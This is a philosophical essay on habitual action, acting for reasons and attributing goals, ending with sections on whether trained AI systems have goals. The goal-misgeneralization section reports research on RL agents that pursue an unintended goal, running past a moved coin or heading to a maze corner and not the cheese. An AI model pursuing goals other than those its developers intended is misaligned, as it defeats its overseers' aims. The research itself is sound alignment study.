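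Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, raise a different problem for appeals to unconscious mental causes. Peter Railton, for example, holds that such causes can make a habitual act one done for a reason, provided they are "of the right kind". But philosophers usually exclude cases like the climber's by requiring the agent to represent his act as a means to his end, or to treat his reason as a reason. Railton says people lack these forms of awareness when they act habitually. Anyone who drops the requirement therefore needs another way to exclude the climber. Kalis and Ometto haven't shown that no other way exists, but an act isn't done for a reason just because an unconscious desire happens to cause it and the act fits that desire.

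Jason Stanley suggests that the missing state is a belief. Miyahara and Robertson, in *The Pragmatic Intelligence of Habits*, describe his example of an American driver who moves to Britain and keeps entering the right-hand lane. According to Stanley, she believes this is the way to pull out safely and treats the belief as certain, so she acts on it without considering whether it might be false, even after learning that people in Britain drive on the left. Miyahara and Robertson object that people revise beliefs in response to evidence but have to break habits. They add that a belief such as "stay two seconds behind the car in front" is too general to explain how a driver works the pedals to keep that distance.

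### The power to step in

Harry Frankfurt rejected claim 1 in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He argued that an action depends on the agent's guidance while it is happening, whatever set it off. For example, a driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary. Bill Pollard applies a similar idea, which he calls intervention control, to habits. He holds that a habitual act is under the agent's control if she can intervene to stop or change it, even if no mental state caused it.

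This explains how the newspaper purchase differs from a sneeze, since the buyer can put the paper back. There is also evidence that people have some control of this kind. Miyahara and Robertson cite a 2010 study in which people inhibited habitual responses by vigilantly watching for them.

But being able to stop doing something doesn't mean doing it intentionally. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, gives the example of biting his nails. He might stop if he learned that the sight disgusted someone, but he never bites them intentionally. The driver who ends up at work could also have turned round if she had noticed where she was going.

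We also can't tell what an act is for from the agent's ability to intervene. Frankfurt's driver could be on his way to the shops or just enjoying the ride. We learn more by asking what would make the agent intervene. If the newspaper cost £50, the buyer would put it back, but this would show only that she cares about money. If she would put it back on finding no news in it, she still cares about the news, and this helps explain why she lets the habit continue. We could then reasonably say that she buys the paper for the news. Even so, the news may be only a standing goal, so the purchase need not be goal-dependent.

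### Intention as part of the act

Kalis and Ometto reject claim 1 for a different reason, which they take from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). On this account, an act is intentional if we can appropriately ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect her to give a reason. The question isn't appropriate if she doesn't know what she is doing, or knows only by observing it. Someone who accidentally leans on a doorbell may notice that she is ringing it, but can't say what she is ringing it for.

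By contrast, a cook reaching for an onion knows, without observing herself, that she is doing so to make risotto for a Christmas dinner. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. It doesn't have to come before the act or occupy the cook's attention. It lasts as long as the act does, and her understanding of how each step serves the next is part of what makes the act intentional.

Kalis and Ometto conclude that someone can act for a reason even if a cue triggers the act without prior deliberation. Suppose a runner decides to stop running because of an injury, but still reaches for her shoes at the usual time. If she can answer "I want to go running" when asked why she is putting them on, she is doing it for a reason. Her earlier decision doesn't change this. She may have changed her mind, or she may remember the decision only when someone questions her.

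People sometimes invent explanations. In a well-known experiment, people chose between identical pairs of tights and explained their choice by the quality of the pair they had picked. Kalis and Ometto reply that these people were wrong about why one pair seemed better, but right that they were choosing the pair they thought was best.

That is a good reply about the tights, but with an old habit the aim itself may be in doubt. The newspaper buyer might say "to get the news" only because she has inferred this goal from her habit, and such an inference isn't practical knowledge. Kalis and Ometto provide no clear way to tell inference from practical knowledge here, since they hold that agents can't be mistaken about the means and ends of their own actions. Her reaction to a paper without news would be better evidence of her goal than her answer.

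The account also seems to imply, surprisingly, that some slips are done for a reason. Suppose a passenger asks the absent-minded driver why she is turning left, and she answers "I'm going to work" before remembering her friend. By Kalis and Ometto's standard, she seems to have been driving to work for a reason, but Douskos would say she was doing so unintentionally. Kalis and Ometto do accept that some habitual behaviour is unintentional. Their example is a group of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and unthinkingly marched away in perfect formation, perhaps without realising it.

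Kalis and Ometto use "habit" broadly, for responses that don't depend on explicit deliberation, working memory or effort. Many such acts depend on a current goal, so an argument that people perform habitual acts in this broad sense for reasons doesn't show the same for habits in Wood and Neal's sense.

### Acting from habit without a reason for the act

According to Owens, a habit can make sense of an intentional act even if the agent sees nothing good about doing it on that occasion. His example is Chris, who arrives at a beach where most people are naked. Chris sees no advantage in keeping his swimming trunks on, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps them on without weighing the arguments for and against. Owens contrasts him with a man who craves sawdust and eats it, although he expects neither enjoyment nor relief. The craving explains the man's behaviour but, unlike Chris's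 habit, doesn't make sense of it as an intentional act.

Owens discusses habits that people acquire by repeatedly choosing to do something. He excludes automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with the tongue. The newspaper habit could qualify, because the buyer originally chose to buy the paper. Owens allows that people usually act on such habits without making a fresh choice.

Owens then compares habits with policies. Someone might adopt a policy of running every morning because she thinks it will add five years to her life. The policy saves her from reconsidering whether to run whenever it rains. But if she learns that running is more likely to give her a seizure, and she still runs simply because it is her policy, her behaviour no longer makes sense. He compares it to acting on a hypnotic suggestion.

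A habit need not depend on its original reasons in this way. A man might go for a walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday he has a habit of walking, but no single reason supports it. Owens thinks it may therefore make sense for him to walk out of habit even if none of those reasons applies.

However, the agent must not think the habit is worthless apart from its usual effects. In Owens's example, Sarah tells an author that she had reservations about a chapter of his book, although she expects no good to come of it. Her honesty makes sense because she thinks truthfulness is valuable for its own sake. Valuing it only for its effects wouldn't make sense of her telling the truth when she knew those effects would be absent.

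We might object that Sarah does have a reason for her act, namely that it is truthful. Owens answers that she doesn't reason from the value of truthfulness to the act, because her habit prevents her from reopening the question. Someone who never considers lying does differ from someone who considers it each time and decides against it. But it remains puzzling how the value of a habit can make sense of an act that neither strengthens the habit nor does any other good. Owens's answer requires us to accept that an intentional act can make sense even if the agent could not have reached it by reasoning about what to do.

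### Habits as a form of intelligence

Miyahara and Robertson ask how habits can be automatic and yet adapt to circumstances. They draw on the American pragmatist John Dewey to argue that habits are intelligent when they work with one another and with a suitable environment.

For example, an experienced driver turning at a junction sees an oncoming car and notices that she could brake or accelerate. If she is habitually cautious, she brakes without comparing the options. Her habits affect what she notices as well as what she does. Road markings and traffic lights help her adjust as conditions change. By contrast, someone who checks their phone whenever they see it has a habit that is poorly connected with their other habits. Notifications and having the phone within easy reach make this worse.

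For Aristotle, a habit is an acquired disposition to perform certain types of action. In their paper on his conception of habit, Bernacer and Murillo contrast the rigid routines that neuroscientists usually call habits with habits that increase a person's rational control over what they do, such as virtues and practical skills. A brave person's habits help them judge which dangers are worth facing, so acting from habit need not mean acting without reason.

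These accounts explain why we shouldn't treat every habit as mindless. But Miyahara and Robertson define intelligent behaviour as behaviour that fits the situation and meets some standard, whether a personal goal, a social norm or a biological need. An agent can behave intelligently in this sense without acting for a reason. In *Introduction*, their survey of the debate, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) doubt that networks of habits and environmental cues can explain why an act makes sense from the agent's point of view unless we also mention her goals, values or plans. They think this matters for deciding whether she is responsible for the act.

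The pragmatist account is still useful in the newspaper case because it suggests looking at what happens after the purchase. If the buyer reads the paper on the train and discusses it at work, her habit is part of a wider pattern that involves the news. If unread copies pile up under her desk, the habit has become isolated from the rest of what she does.

### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

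People don't always know their reasons for acting. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill describes someone who runs for the last bus and misses it by a wide margin. She might have been trying to reach the bus before it left, or hoping that the driver would see her and wait, but she may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing it. Butterfill thinks there could still be a particular reason why she ran.

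He therefore distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He calls the first kind "information-based but unreflective" and the second "actions done for reasons". The agent has a purpose in both kinds. The woman running for the bus wants to catch it, even if she hasn't considered why running might help.

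Butterfill links the two kinds of action to rival theories of what determines an agent's reasons. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason for choosing lilies might be that she likes them, or that she appreciates any flowers. On a mentalist theory, Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these is his reason. On a teleological theory, it depends on the conditions under which acts of this type achieve their purpose. In Ruth Millikan's version, these are the conditions that explain past successes. If buying lilies has cheered people up because they liked lilies, Ashwin's reason is that Sarah likes lilies. Butterfill argues that the mentalist theory is right about actions done for reasons and the teleological theory is right about unreflective actions.

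On the teleological theory, reasons that held only in the past can sometimes explain an act. If Sarah no longer likes lilies, the fact that people used to like them can still explain why Ashwin buys them, although his plan will now fail. But this explanation works only if he intends to cheer her up. Past successes can determine how his act was supposed to achieve this, but they don't give him the intention.

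Suppose Ashwin no longer cares whether Sarah is cheerful, and he buys lilies only because passing the florist triggers the purchase. This doesn't fit either of Butterfill's kinds of purposive action. We could add a third category, for acts that occur because similar acts *used to be* reasonable. This would describe many habits left over from past goals and explain them by reference to reasons. But the agent would not now be acting for those reasons, which would explain only why the habit formed.

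It can be hard to tell whether an agent has lost a purpose. Butterfill describes a devaluation experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which illness made rats averse to the sugar solution they had earned by pressing a lever. When they were given the lever again, they initially pressed it as vigorously as rats that still liked the solution. Once they encountered the solution again, they avoided it and stopped pressing. Butterfill infers that they had been pressing to get something they didn't yet know they disliked.

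On the usual interpretation of such tests, the rats initially pressed out of habit. This explains the initial pressing as well as Butterfill's proposal does, but it has more trouble explaining why the rats stopped so suddenly. The buyer could be like these rats, still wanting the paper until she opens it one morning and finds that the news bores her. Until then, she would still have that goal, even though achieving it would disappoint her.

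### When the agent has given up the goal

Suppose the buyer knows she no longer wants the news but still picks up the paper when she orders coffee. The accounts imply different answers about whether she buys it for the news and whether "it's just a habit" excuses her.

| Account | Does she buy the paper for the news? | What follows for "it's just a habit" |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's causal account | No, because she has no present desire for the news to cause the purchase | If no other desire or intention caused it, the purchase wasn't her action |
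| Clarke's standing intention | Only if she still has a policy of getting the news | If she has the policy, the habit carries out her intention and doesn't excuse her |
| Pollard's intervention control | Control alone doesn't settle this | It is a weak excuse if she noticed and could have stopped |
| Kalis and Ometto | Only if getting the news is how she understands the purchase while making it | It excuses her if she didn't know what she was doing |
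| Owens | No, though the purchase may be intentional if she values the habit for its own sake | It may make sense of the purchase without excusing it |
| Miyahara and Robertson | Probably not, if the habit no longer fits with her other habits and goals | She may be responsible for how she has arranged her habits and surroundings |
| Butterfill | No, because both kinds of purposive action require a present purpose | It denies that she had this purpose, but doesn't settle whether she is responsible |

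A defender of the causal account might reply, following Dretske, that her old desire still helps to explain the purchase. But Davidson also wanted a reason to show what the agent sees in her action, and a desire she no longer has can't show what she sees in the purchase now.

Stanley's theory has a similar problem. The American driver keeps entering the right-hand lane because she still wants to drive safely but has the wrong settled belief about how to do it. The newspaper buyer may be right to believe that buying the paper is a way to get the news, but she doesn't want the news, so her belief gives her no reason to act.

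Kalis and Ometto note that Anscombe recognised backward-looking motives, as when someone says "I did it because he killed my brother". The agent sees the past event as counting in favour of the act. "Because I used to want the news" isn't normally a reason of this kind. It explains why the buyer has the habit, but not why she should buy a paper today. If she said "because my father always bought it", the past might give her a present reason, but she would then be buying the paper for her father's sake.

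So if the buyer has really given up the news as a goal, none of these accounts gives good grounds for saying that she still buys the paper to get it. They differ on whether she still acts intentionally. Under Owens's condition, the purchase can still make sense as something she chooses to do if she thinks that buying a printed paper every day is a worthwhile custom, but not if she valued the habit only because it kept her informed and knows that she no longer cares about that.

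### What the excuse excuses

Someone who says "It's just a habit" may be denying a motive or denying responsibility. Suppose the newspaper starts campaigning for a cause the buyer's friend considers disgraceful, and he accuses her of supporting it. If she buys the paper only because ordering coffee triggers the purchase, she can truthfully reply that she doesn't buy it for its politics. But he may also object that she gives the publisher money every day. The habit is a weaker defence against this objection, because the publisher receives the money whatever her reasons are, and she could put the paper back.

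She has a better excuse if she has resolved to stop and picks up a copy while distracted by a conversation. Douskos argues that slips like this result from a failure of attention, not from weakness of will or a hidden motive. So the purchase is evidence that she wasn't paying attention, but not that her resolution was insincere.

It becomes less convincing if the same thing happens every week. Miyahara and Robertson point out that people may not control a habit while it is operating, but can control it over time by changing their surroundings. After several such mornings, the buyer knows what happens when she orders coffee at that counter. She could ask the barista to remind her, or buy her coffee somewhere that doesn't sell newspapers. Her friend can reasonably blame her for doing neither, even if he accepts that she didn't mean to buy the paper this morning.

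People can't take such precautions against a habit they don't know they have. Douskos imagines Sam, who often interrupts people without realising it. "It's just a habit" would be a reasonable excuse the first time someone complains, but from then on he knows he has a habit to watch for.

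## Attributing goals to agents that do not store them

Sam's friends might explain his interruptions by saying that he wants to be the centre of attention. This could help them predict when he will interrupt, even if he has never had that thought and nothing in his brain represents the goal. Being the centre of attention would then be a tacit goal, one that describes an agent's behaviour well although no separate part of the agent represents it.

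### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

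Dennett told this story in a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor held that believing or wanting something means standing in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner language, and that this sentence represents what the person believes or wants. The chess program seems to have a belief or desire without containing any such sentence.

Dennett argues that we attribute beliefs and goals by taking the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, the system has those beliefs and goals if this reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether they are really inside it. He applies the same standard to people, so the newspaper buyer wants the news if assuming that she does predicts her behaviour well, whatever her brain contains.

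An exchange between the physiologist Denis Noble and the philosopher Charles Taylor suggests why a goal might explain behaviour even if no single internal state corresponds to it. Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls objecting in 1967 that Taylor's defence of explanation by purposes seemed to require a gap in the physical causes. Taylor replied that every piece of behaviour could have a matching neural event, yet only the behaviour might form an explanatory pattern. Suppose the buyer gets the news from a paper on Monday, her phone on Tuesday and a colleague on Wednesday. The neural events may have little in common, but the three acts are all ways of getting the news.

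### Why prediction isn't enough

Representationalists such as Fodor object that a prediction can succeed without identifying what produces the behaviour. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees with Dennett that we can usefully describe a system by attitudes it doesn't explicitly represent. But he thinks we should ask how such a description relates to what the system does represent. He imagines several ways in which a program might come to bring its queen out early:

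- It has a general rule for setting itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The rule usually applies early in the game, when that piece is the queen. Nobody would find the queen mentioned in the rule, but the program represents the goal of deploying her during play.
- It considers its lowest-rated pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring system favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in the game, so it turns to the queen too soon.
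- It uses poor tactics to control the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until the only way to protect its knights is to bring out the queen.
- It follows an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game, but doesn't represent this instruction to itself.

Someone who expects an early queen will do well against any of these programs. But different changes should stop the behaviour in each case:

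| What produces the early queen moves | A change that should stop them |
|---|---|
| A goal the program sets during play | Rating another piece above the queen |
| The order in which it considers pieces | Giving less weight to aggression early in the game |
| Opponents' responses to its tactics | Playing opponents who don't draw the queen out |
| A direct instruction | Removing the instruction |

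In the third case, Cummins says, bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal. People's habits can work the same way. Suppose a café owner puts newspapers beside the till so that customers will pick one up. A customer may then buy a paper every day as though she wanted to keep up with events, but the goal that best explains her habit is the owner's goal of selling papers.

The direct instruction is the closest to a habit. Cummins argues that a program can execute a rule without believing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule about stretching. To believe something, a system must be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. The chess program can do neither with its instruction about the queen.

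Cummins makes the same point about expertise. When an appliance won't start, a novice remembers that appliances don't work unplugged and infers that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug. The expert is faster but makes different mistakes, because she no longer reasons from what she knows about appliances. Cummins thinks that if all that remains is a rule she executes, it is no longer knowledge. Similarly, a habit could preserve a useful response without preserving the goal the person once worked it out from.

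Fodor's defenders answer Dennett with a related distinction between the rules for manipulating representations and the representations themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998). No computer can explicitly represent every rule it follows, since some have to be built in. But if a belief or desire plays a causal role in a piece of reasoning, the system must represent its content. Other attitudes can follow from what the system represents. For example, most people have always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though they may never have thought about it.

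This answer works well for rules of inference, which people follow without stating them to themselves. It less clearly covers Dennett's case, because the tendency to bring out the queen helps explain the program's moves and might follow from many parts of the program at once. We could say the program has a tacit goal, or that it has only a disposition. Strictly speaking, a tacit goal isn't a goal, because the agent doesn't represent it.

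Dennett could accept all of Cummins's distinctions, because an observer can also try to predict the effects of the changes in the table. An observer who considers enough changes will learn a good deal about what produces the behaviour. Predicting a behaviour in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence for a goal, and predicting what happens after a well-chosen change is much better evidence. Dennett and Cummins would still disagree about systems that behave alike after every possible change but work differently inside.

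### McFarland's three kinds of system

In 1989, the ethologist David McFarland distinguished three ways in which a system can be related to a goal:

- A goal-achieving system registers when it has reached a goal state, but its circumstances largely determine whether it gets there.
- A goal-seeking system tends towards a goal state without representing it.
- A goal-directed system represents the goal state, and this representation guides its behaviour.

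The blog post *Goal attaining systems* (2011) illustrates the same three categories. A doorbell buzzer is goal-achieving because it sounds when someone presses the button but does nothing to attract visitors. A marble in a bowl is goal-seeking because it ends up at the bottom without detecting that it is heading there. A thermostat is goal-directed because it compares the room's temperature with a setting.

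The thermostat hardly values being at 20°C, so it doesn't have a goal in the sense that a person does, but it does have a separate part that sets the temperature it maintains. If someone turns the dial, the same machinery will maintain a different temperature. The marble has no such part. One way to look for a stored goal is therefore to ask whether changing one part of a system would redirect the rest of its behaviour towards another outcome.

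By this standard, the newspaper habit may be goal-seeking with respect to the news. The buyer gets the news because of how her habit and the café are arranged, without representing the news when she reaches for the paper.

In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), McFarland debated with other scientists and philosophers whether they needed the concept of goal-directed behaviour to study animals. He doubted that they did, according to the publisher's description. Noble, who also took part, recalls that McFarland questioned whether intentions affect behaviour at all or are only feelings that people experience.

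The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes often took McFarland's side in these discussions, but her main point was about explanation. She argued that when we ascribe an intention in everyday life, we don't usually commit ourselves to the existence of a corresponding physical state. The right explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking. "She likes to keep up with the news" may satisfy a stranger who wonders why the buyer spends money on a newspaper, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether she would stop buying it if it no longer contained news.

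### Goals people infer from their own habits

People also attribute goals to themselves, sometimes on much the same evidence an observer would use. Wood and Neal draw on research suggesting that people have limited access to the causes of their behaviour. When their inner states are weak or ambiguous, people may have to infer them from what they do. Wood and Neal add that people readily attribute humanlike dispositions even to animals and inanimate objects. Like the chess designer, the newspaper buyer may therefore be noticing a regular pattern and naming a goal that would make sense of it.

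It isn't clear how much people rely on their habits when they make such inferences. In a diary study that Wood and Neal describe, participants thought their habits depended less on their inner dispositions than their other behaviour did, and revealed less about them. This makes sense if people's ideas about themselves depend mostly on memories of particular events, since habits rely on procedural memory instead.

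Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger proposed, by contrast, that habits inform a separate, intuitive sense of self. In a related experiment, people judged themselves on traits from a field in which they had either a lot of experience or very little. When athletes judged their athletic traits, for example, they showed more activity in brain areas associated with habits, whereas actors judging the same traits in themselves relied on other brain areas. This suggests that experience changes how people judge themselves, but it doesn't show that the athletes inferred goals from their habits, and Wood and Neal leave that question open.

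An inferred goal can be wrong about the past and still become the standard by which a person corrects a habit, as Wood and Neal suggest. Suppose the buyer originally bought the paper for the crossword but has forgotten this. The process might go as follows:

1. She notices that she buys a paper every morning and concludes that she cares about the news.
2. This conclusion gives her a standard for judging whether her mornings are going well.
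3. One day she realises that she has read only the sports pages for a month, which falls short of the standard.
4. She makes herself read the front page, or switches to a paper with better reporting.
5. She checks again later, and stops making an effort once she feels well informed.

Before the first step, she had no standard by which reading only the sports pages was a failure. Similarly, once Wood and Neal's student decides that her homework habit shows a concern for academic achievement, she can notice when she is browsing the web instead and try to stop.

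The inferred goal remains separate from the habit. Ordering coffee may still trigger the newspaper purchase directly, and the goal matters only when the buyer compares the result with what she thinks she wants. Overriding the habit also takes self-control, which she may lack when tired. So her purchase could remain independent of any goal on most mornings, even though her choice of newspaper over several months depends on a goal she adopted only after the habit formed.

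Some computer models of behaviour suggest how an explicit goal could develop from a routine. In CLARION, which Wood and Neal mention, procedural knowledge controls habitual responses, and over time the model extracts explicit rules from those responses and refines them. Routines could therefore give rise to goals without an earlier goal to copy, though the model doesn't establish how often this happens in people.

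Inferred goals make devaluation tests harder to interpret. If the newspaper stops printing news and the buyer stops buying it, the test can show that she had lately been buying it for the news, but not that this was her goal when the habit formed. She might have started to care about the news only after mistaking it for her reason for buying the paper.

The test can also show whether an inferred goal has come to help control behaviour. If the buyer keeps buying the paper after it drops the news, and now says that she has always liked the feel of newsprint, she is probably fitting her explanation to her behaviour. If she stops, or finds another paper, wanting the news now helps control what she does. In that case, her claim to buy the paper for the news was false when she first made it, but became true partly because she believed it.

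### Which trained systems have goals

Researchers usually can't ask artificial systems about their past goals, but they often know exactly how the systems learned. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that a system's learning history determines whether it has goals. He starts with Dretske's idea that a system acts only if learning has recruited an internal state to cause its output.

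Butlin thinks Dretske's condition is too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to each category, received the correct label and adjusted the connections in its network. Patterns of activity correlated with pandas came to produce the answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the condition, but it performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

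According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to the consequences of its outputs. Its training used supervised learning, which provides the correct answer to each input, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect the situations it faces later.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Some actions in these games earn no points but make higher scores possible. Suppose one move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a position worth 10 points. If DQN discounts rewards by 10% per step of delay, it should learn to value the first move at 1 and the second at 0.9 × 10 = 9. It will then choose the second move because of what that move made possible in the past.

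For Butlin, a system is an agent with goals if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning, and this process is sensitive to how outputs contribute to rewards over a whole series of interactions. This has some surprising consequences:

- A system trained by reinforcement learning still has goals after engineers switch off its learning, because that learning still explains what it does.
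- A second system could learn by supervised learning to copy all of the first system's behaviour and still have no goals.
- A language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, because its outputs during training never affected its later inputs.

Butlin notes that developers also fine-tune some language models with reinforcement learning, so his argument about models trained only on prediction doesn't settle whether the fine-tuned models have goals.

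The second consequence is the hardest to accept, since it means that no behavioural test could distinguish the system with goals from the one without them. Dennett would say that both have goals or neither does. Butlin accepts this consequence because he thinks that goals set standards of success and that a history of learning explains where those standards come from. His view resembles historical theories of function, and he likewise denies that a perfect duplicate of a person, created by chance, would be an agent from the start.

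Butlin's account also differs from psychology's distinction between goals and habits. DQN chooses actions by their cached values, which many researchers regard as the basis of habits. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act in a goal-directed way as opposed to habitually. DQN could therefore have a goal in his sense while acting entirely out of habit. This is similar to Wood and Neal's restrictive sense of "goal directed".

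### The moved coin

Even if reinforcement learning gives a system a goal, we may not be able to tell from the rewards alone which goal it has. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. Their agents had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

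This result counts against saying that the agents were trying to get the coin but lacked the ability. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between at least three other descriptions, however. The agents may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level or of moving to the right, or they may have had no stored goal, only a set of responses to what was on the screen, such as jumping when an obstacle appeared. A level that ended on the left would help separate the first two, and blocking the usual route would show how far the agents adjusted to reach the end.

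The agents resemble the rats that repeated a left turn after the experimenters had moved their starting point. Running to the right persisted because it had led to the coin, so on a historical view its purpose was to reach the coin. On a view based on present organisation, it had a different purpose. Butlin's account doesn't determine whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level, because going to either earned the same rewards throughout training.

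In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues later studied a network from a similar experiment. An agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity in these channels.

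These channels worked a little like a thermostat dial, though less reliably. Their effect is better evidence of a stored target than the agent's route alone, and it suggests that "it wants to reach the corner" would have been too simple a description. The researchers concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context. A single failure in an unfamiliar maze therefore doesn't show that a network has lost track of the outcome its training rewarded.

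### Plans inside a trained network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a system trained without a planning procedure can learn to plan, not just form habits. They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning matters because the player can't pull a box back after pushing it into a corner. The network's designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a method for searching through possible moves.

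The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity, and the probes could predict which way the agent would later push boxes across particular squares. The predicted moves formed plans, which the network developed and revised before acting. Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent different plans. The agent's behaviour often changed to match them.

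The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect if it used that time to plan. Together, these findings are good evidence that it represented future events and used those representations to choose its actions. So a system's training method doesn't determine what it represents, and a system could meet Butlin's historical condition with or without internal plans.

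The experiment doesn't establish everything Dickinson's definition requires. The network represented what its actions would lead to, but the researchers didn't test whether its plans would change immediately if getting a box onto a target lost its value. A network could plan flexibly for one fixed outcome and still be unable to stop pursuing it once it lost its value.

### Measuring goal-directedness

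Behavioural measures avoid the need to look inside a system, but they have to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. In outline, the measure compares three levels of performance:

- goal-directedness = (actual performance − baseline performance) ÷ (performance expected from full use of its abilities − baseline performance)

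The researchers estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks. For example, to build a tall tower from blocks, a model may need to measure the blocks, work out which to combine and carry out its plan. Suppose its results on these steps imply that it could build a tower 20 units high, while choosing at random would produce one 10 units high. If it builds a tower of 16 units, its goal-directedness is (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6.

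Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested weren't fully goal-directed by this measure. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their overall performance. Encouraging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

A high score on this measure shows that a model applied its abilities to a goal the researchers supplied. It does not show whether the model has a goal of its own, how it represented the supplied goal, or whether it would pursue that goal without instructions. A model could also score well because of a habit that happened to suit the task.

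If we measured how well informed the newspaper buyer was against how well informed she could be, she might score 0.3. This low score would fit a habit left over from an old interest in the news, but it would also fit a mild interest that she still has. To decide between them, we would need to know how she behaves when the news changes.

### What each kind of evidence supports

An agent's behaviour supports claims about which outcomes the agent reaches and which changes affect what it does. If Sam interrupts more when others are getting attention and stops when he already has it, we can say he acts as though he wants to be the centre of attention. The more changes in his behaviour this description predicts, the stronger the case for a tacit goal. But we would need further evidence to show that he represents this outcome.

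Evidence about an agent's history supports claims about why it behaves as it does. Training records can show that CoinRun agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, and a diary might show that the buyer originally wanted the crossword. On a historical theory, such evidence can also support a claim about what the behaviour is for. But it can't show which of several outcomes an agent now represents if those outcomes always occurred together.

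Internal evidence supports claims about what the agent represents and uses. After finding a pattern of activity that matches an outcome, we need to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too. If it does, as in the maze and Sokoban experiments, the representation helps guide what the agent does. To call the outcome a goal in the full sense, we would also need evidence that the agent values it, for example that it stops pursuing the outcome when the outcome loses its worth.
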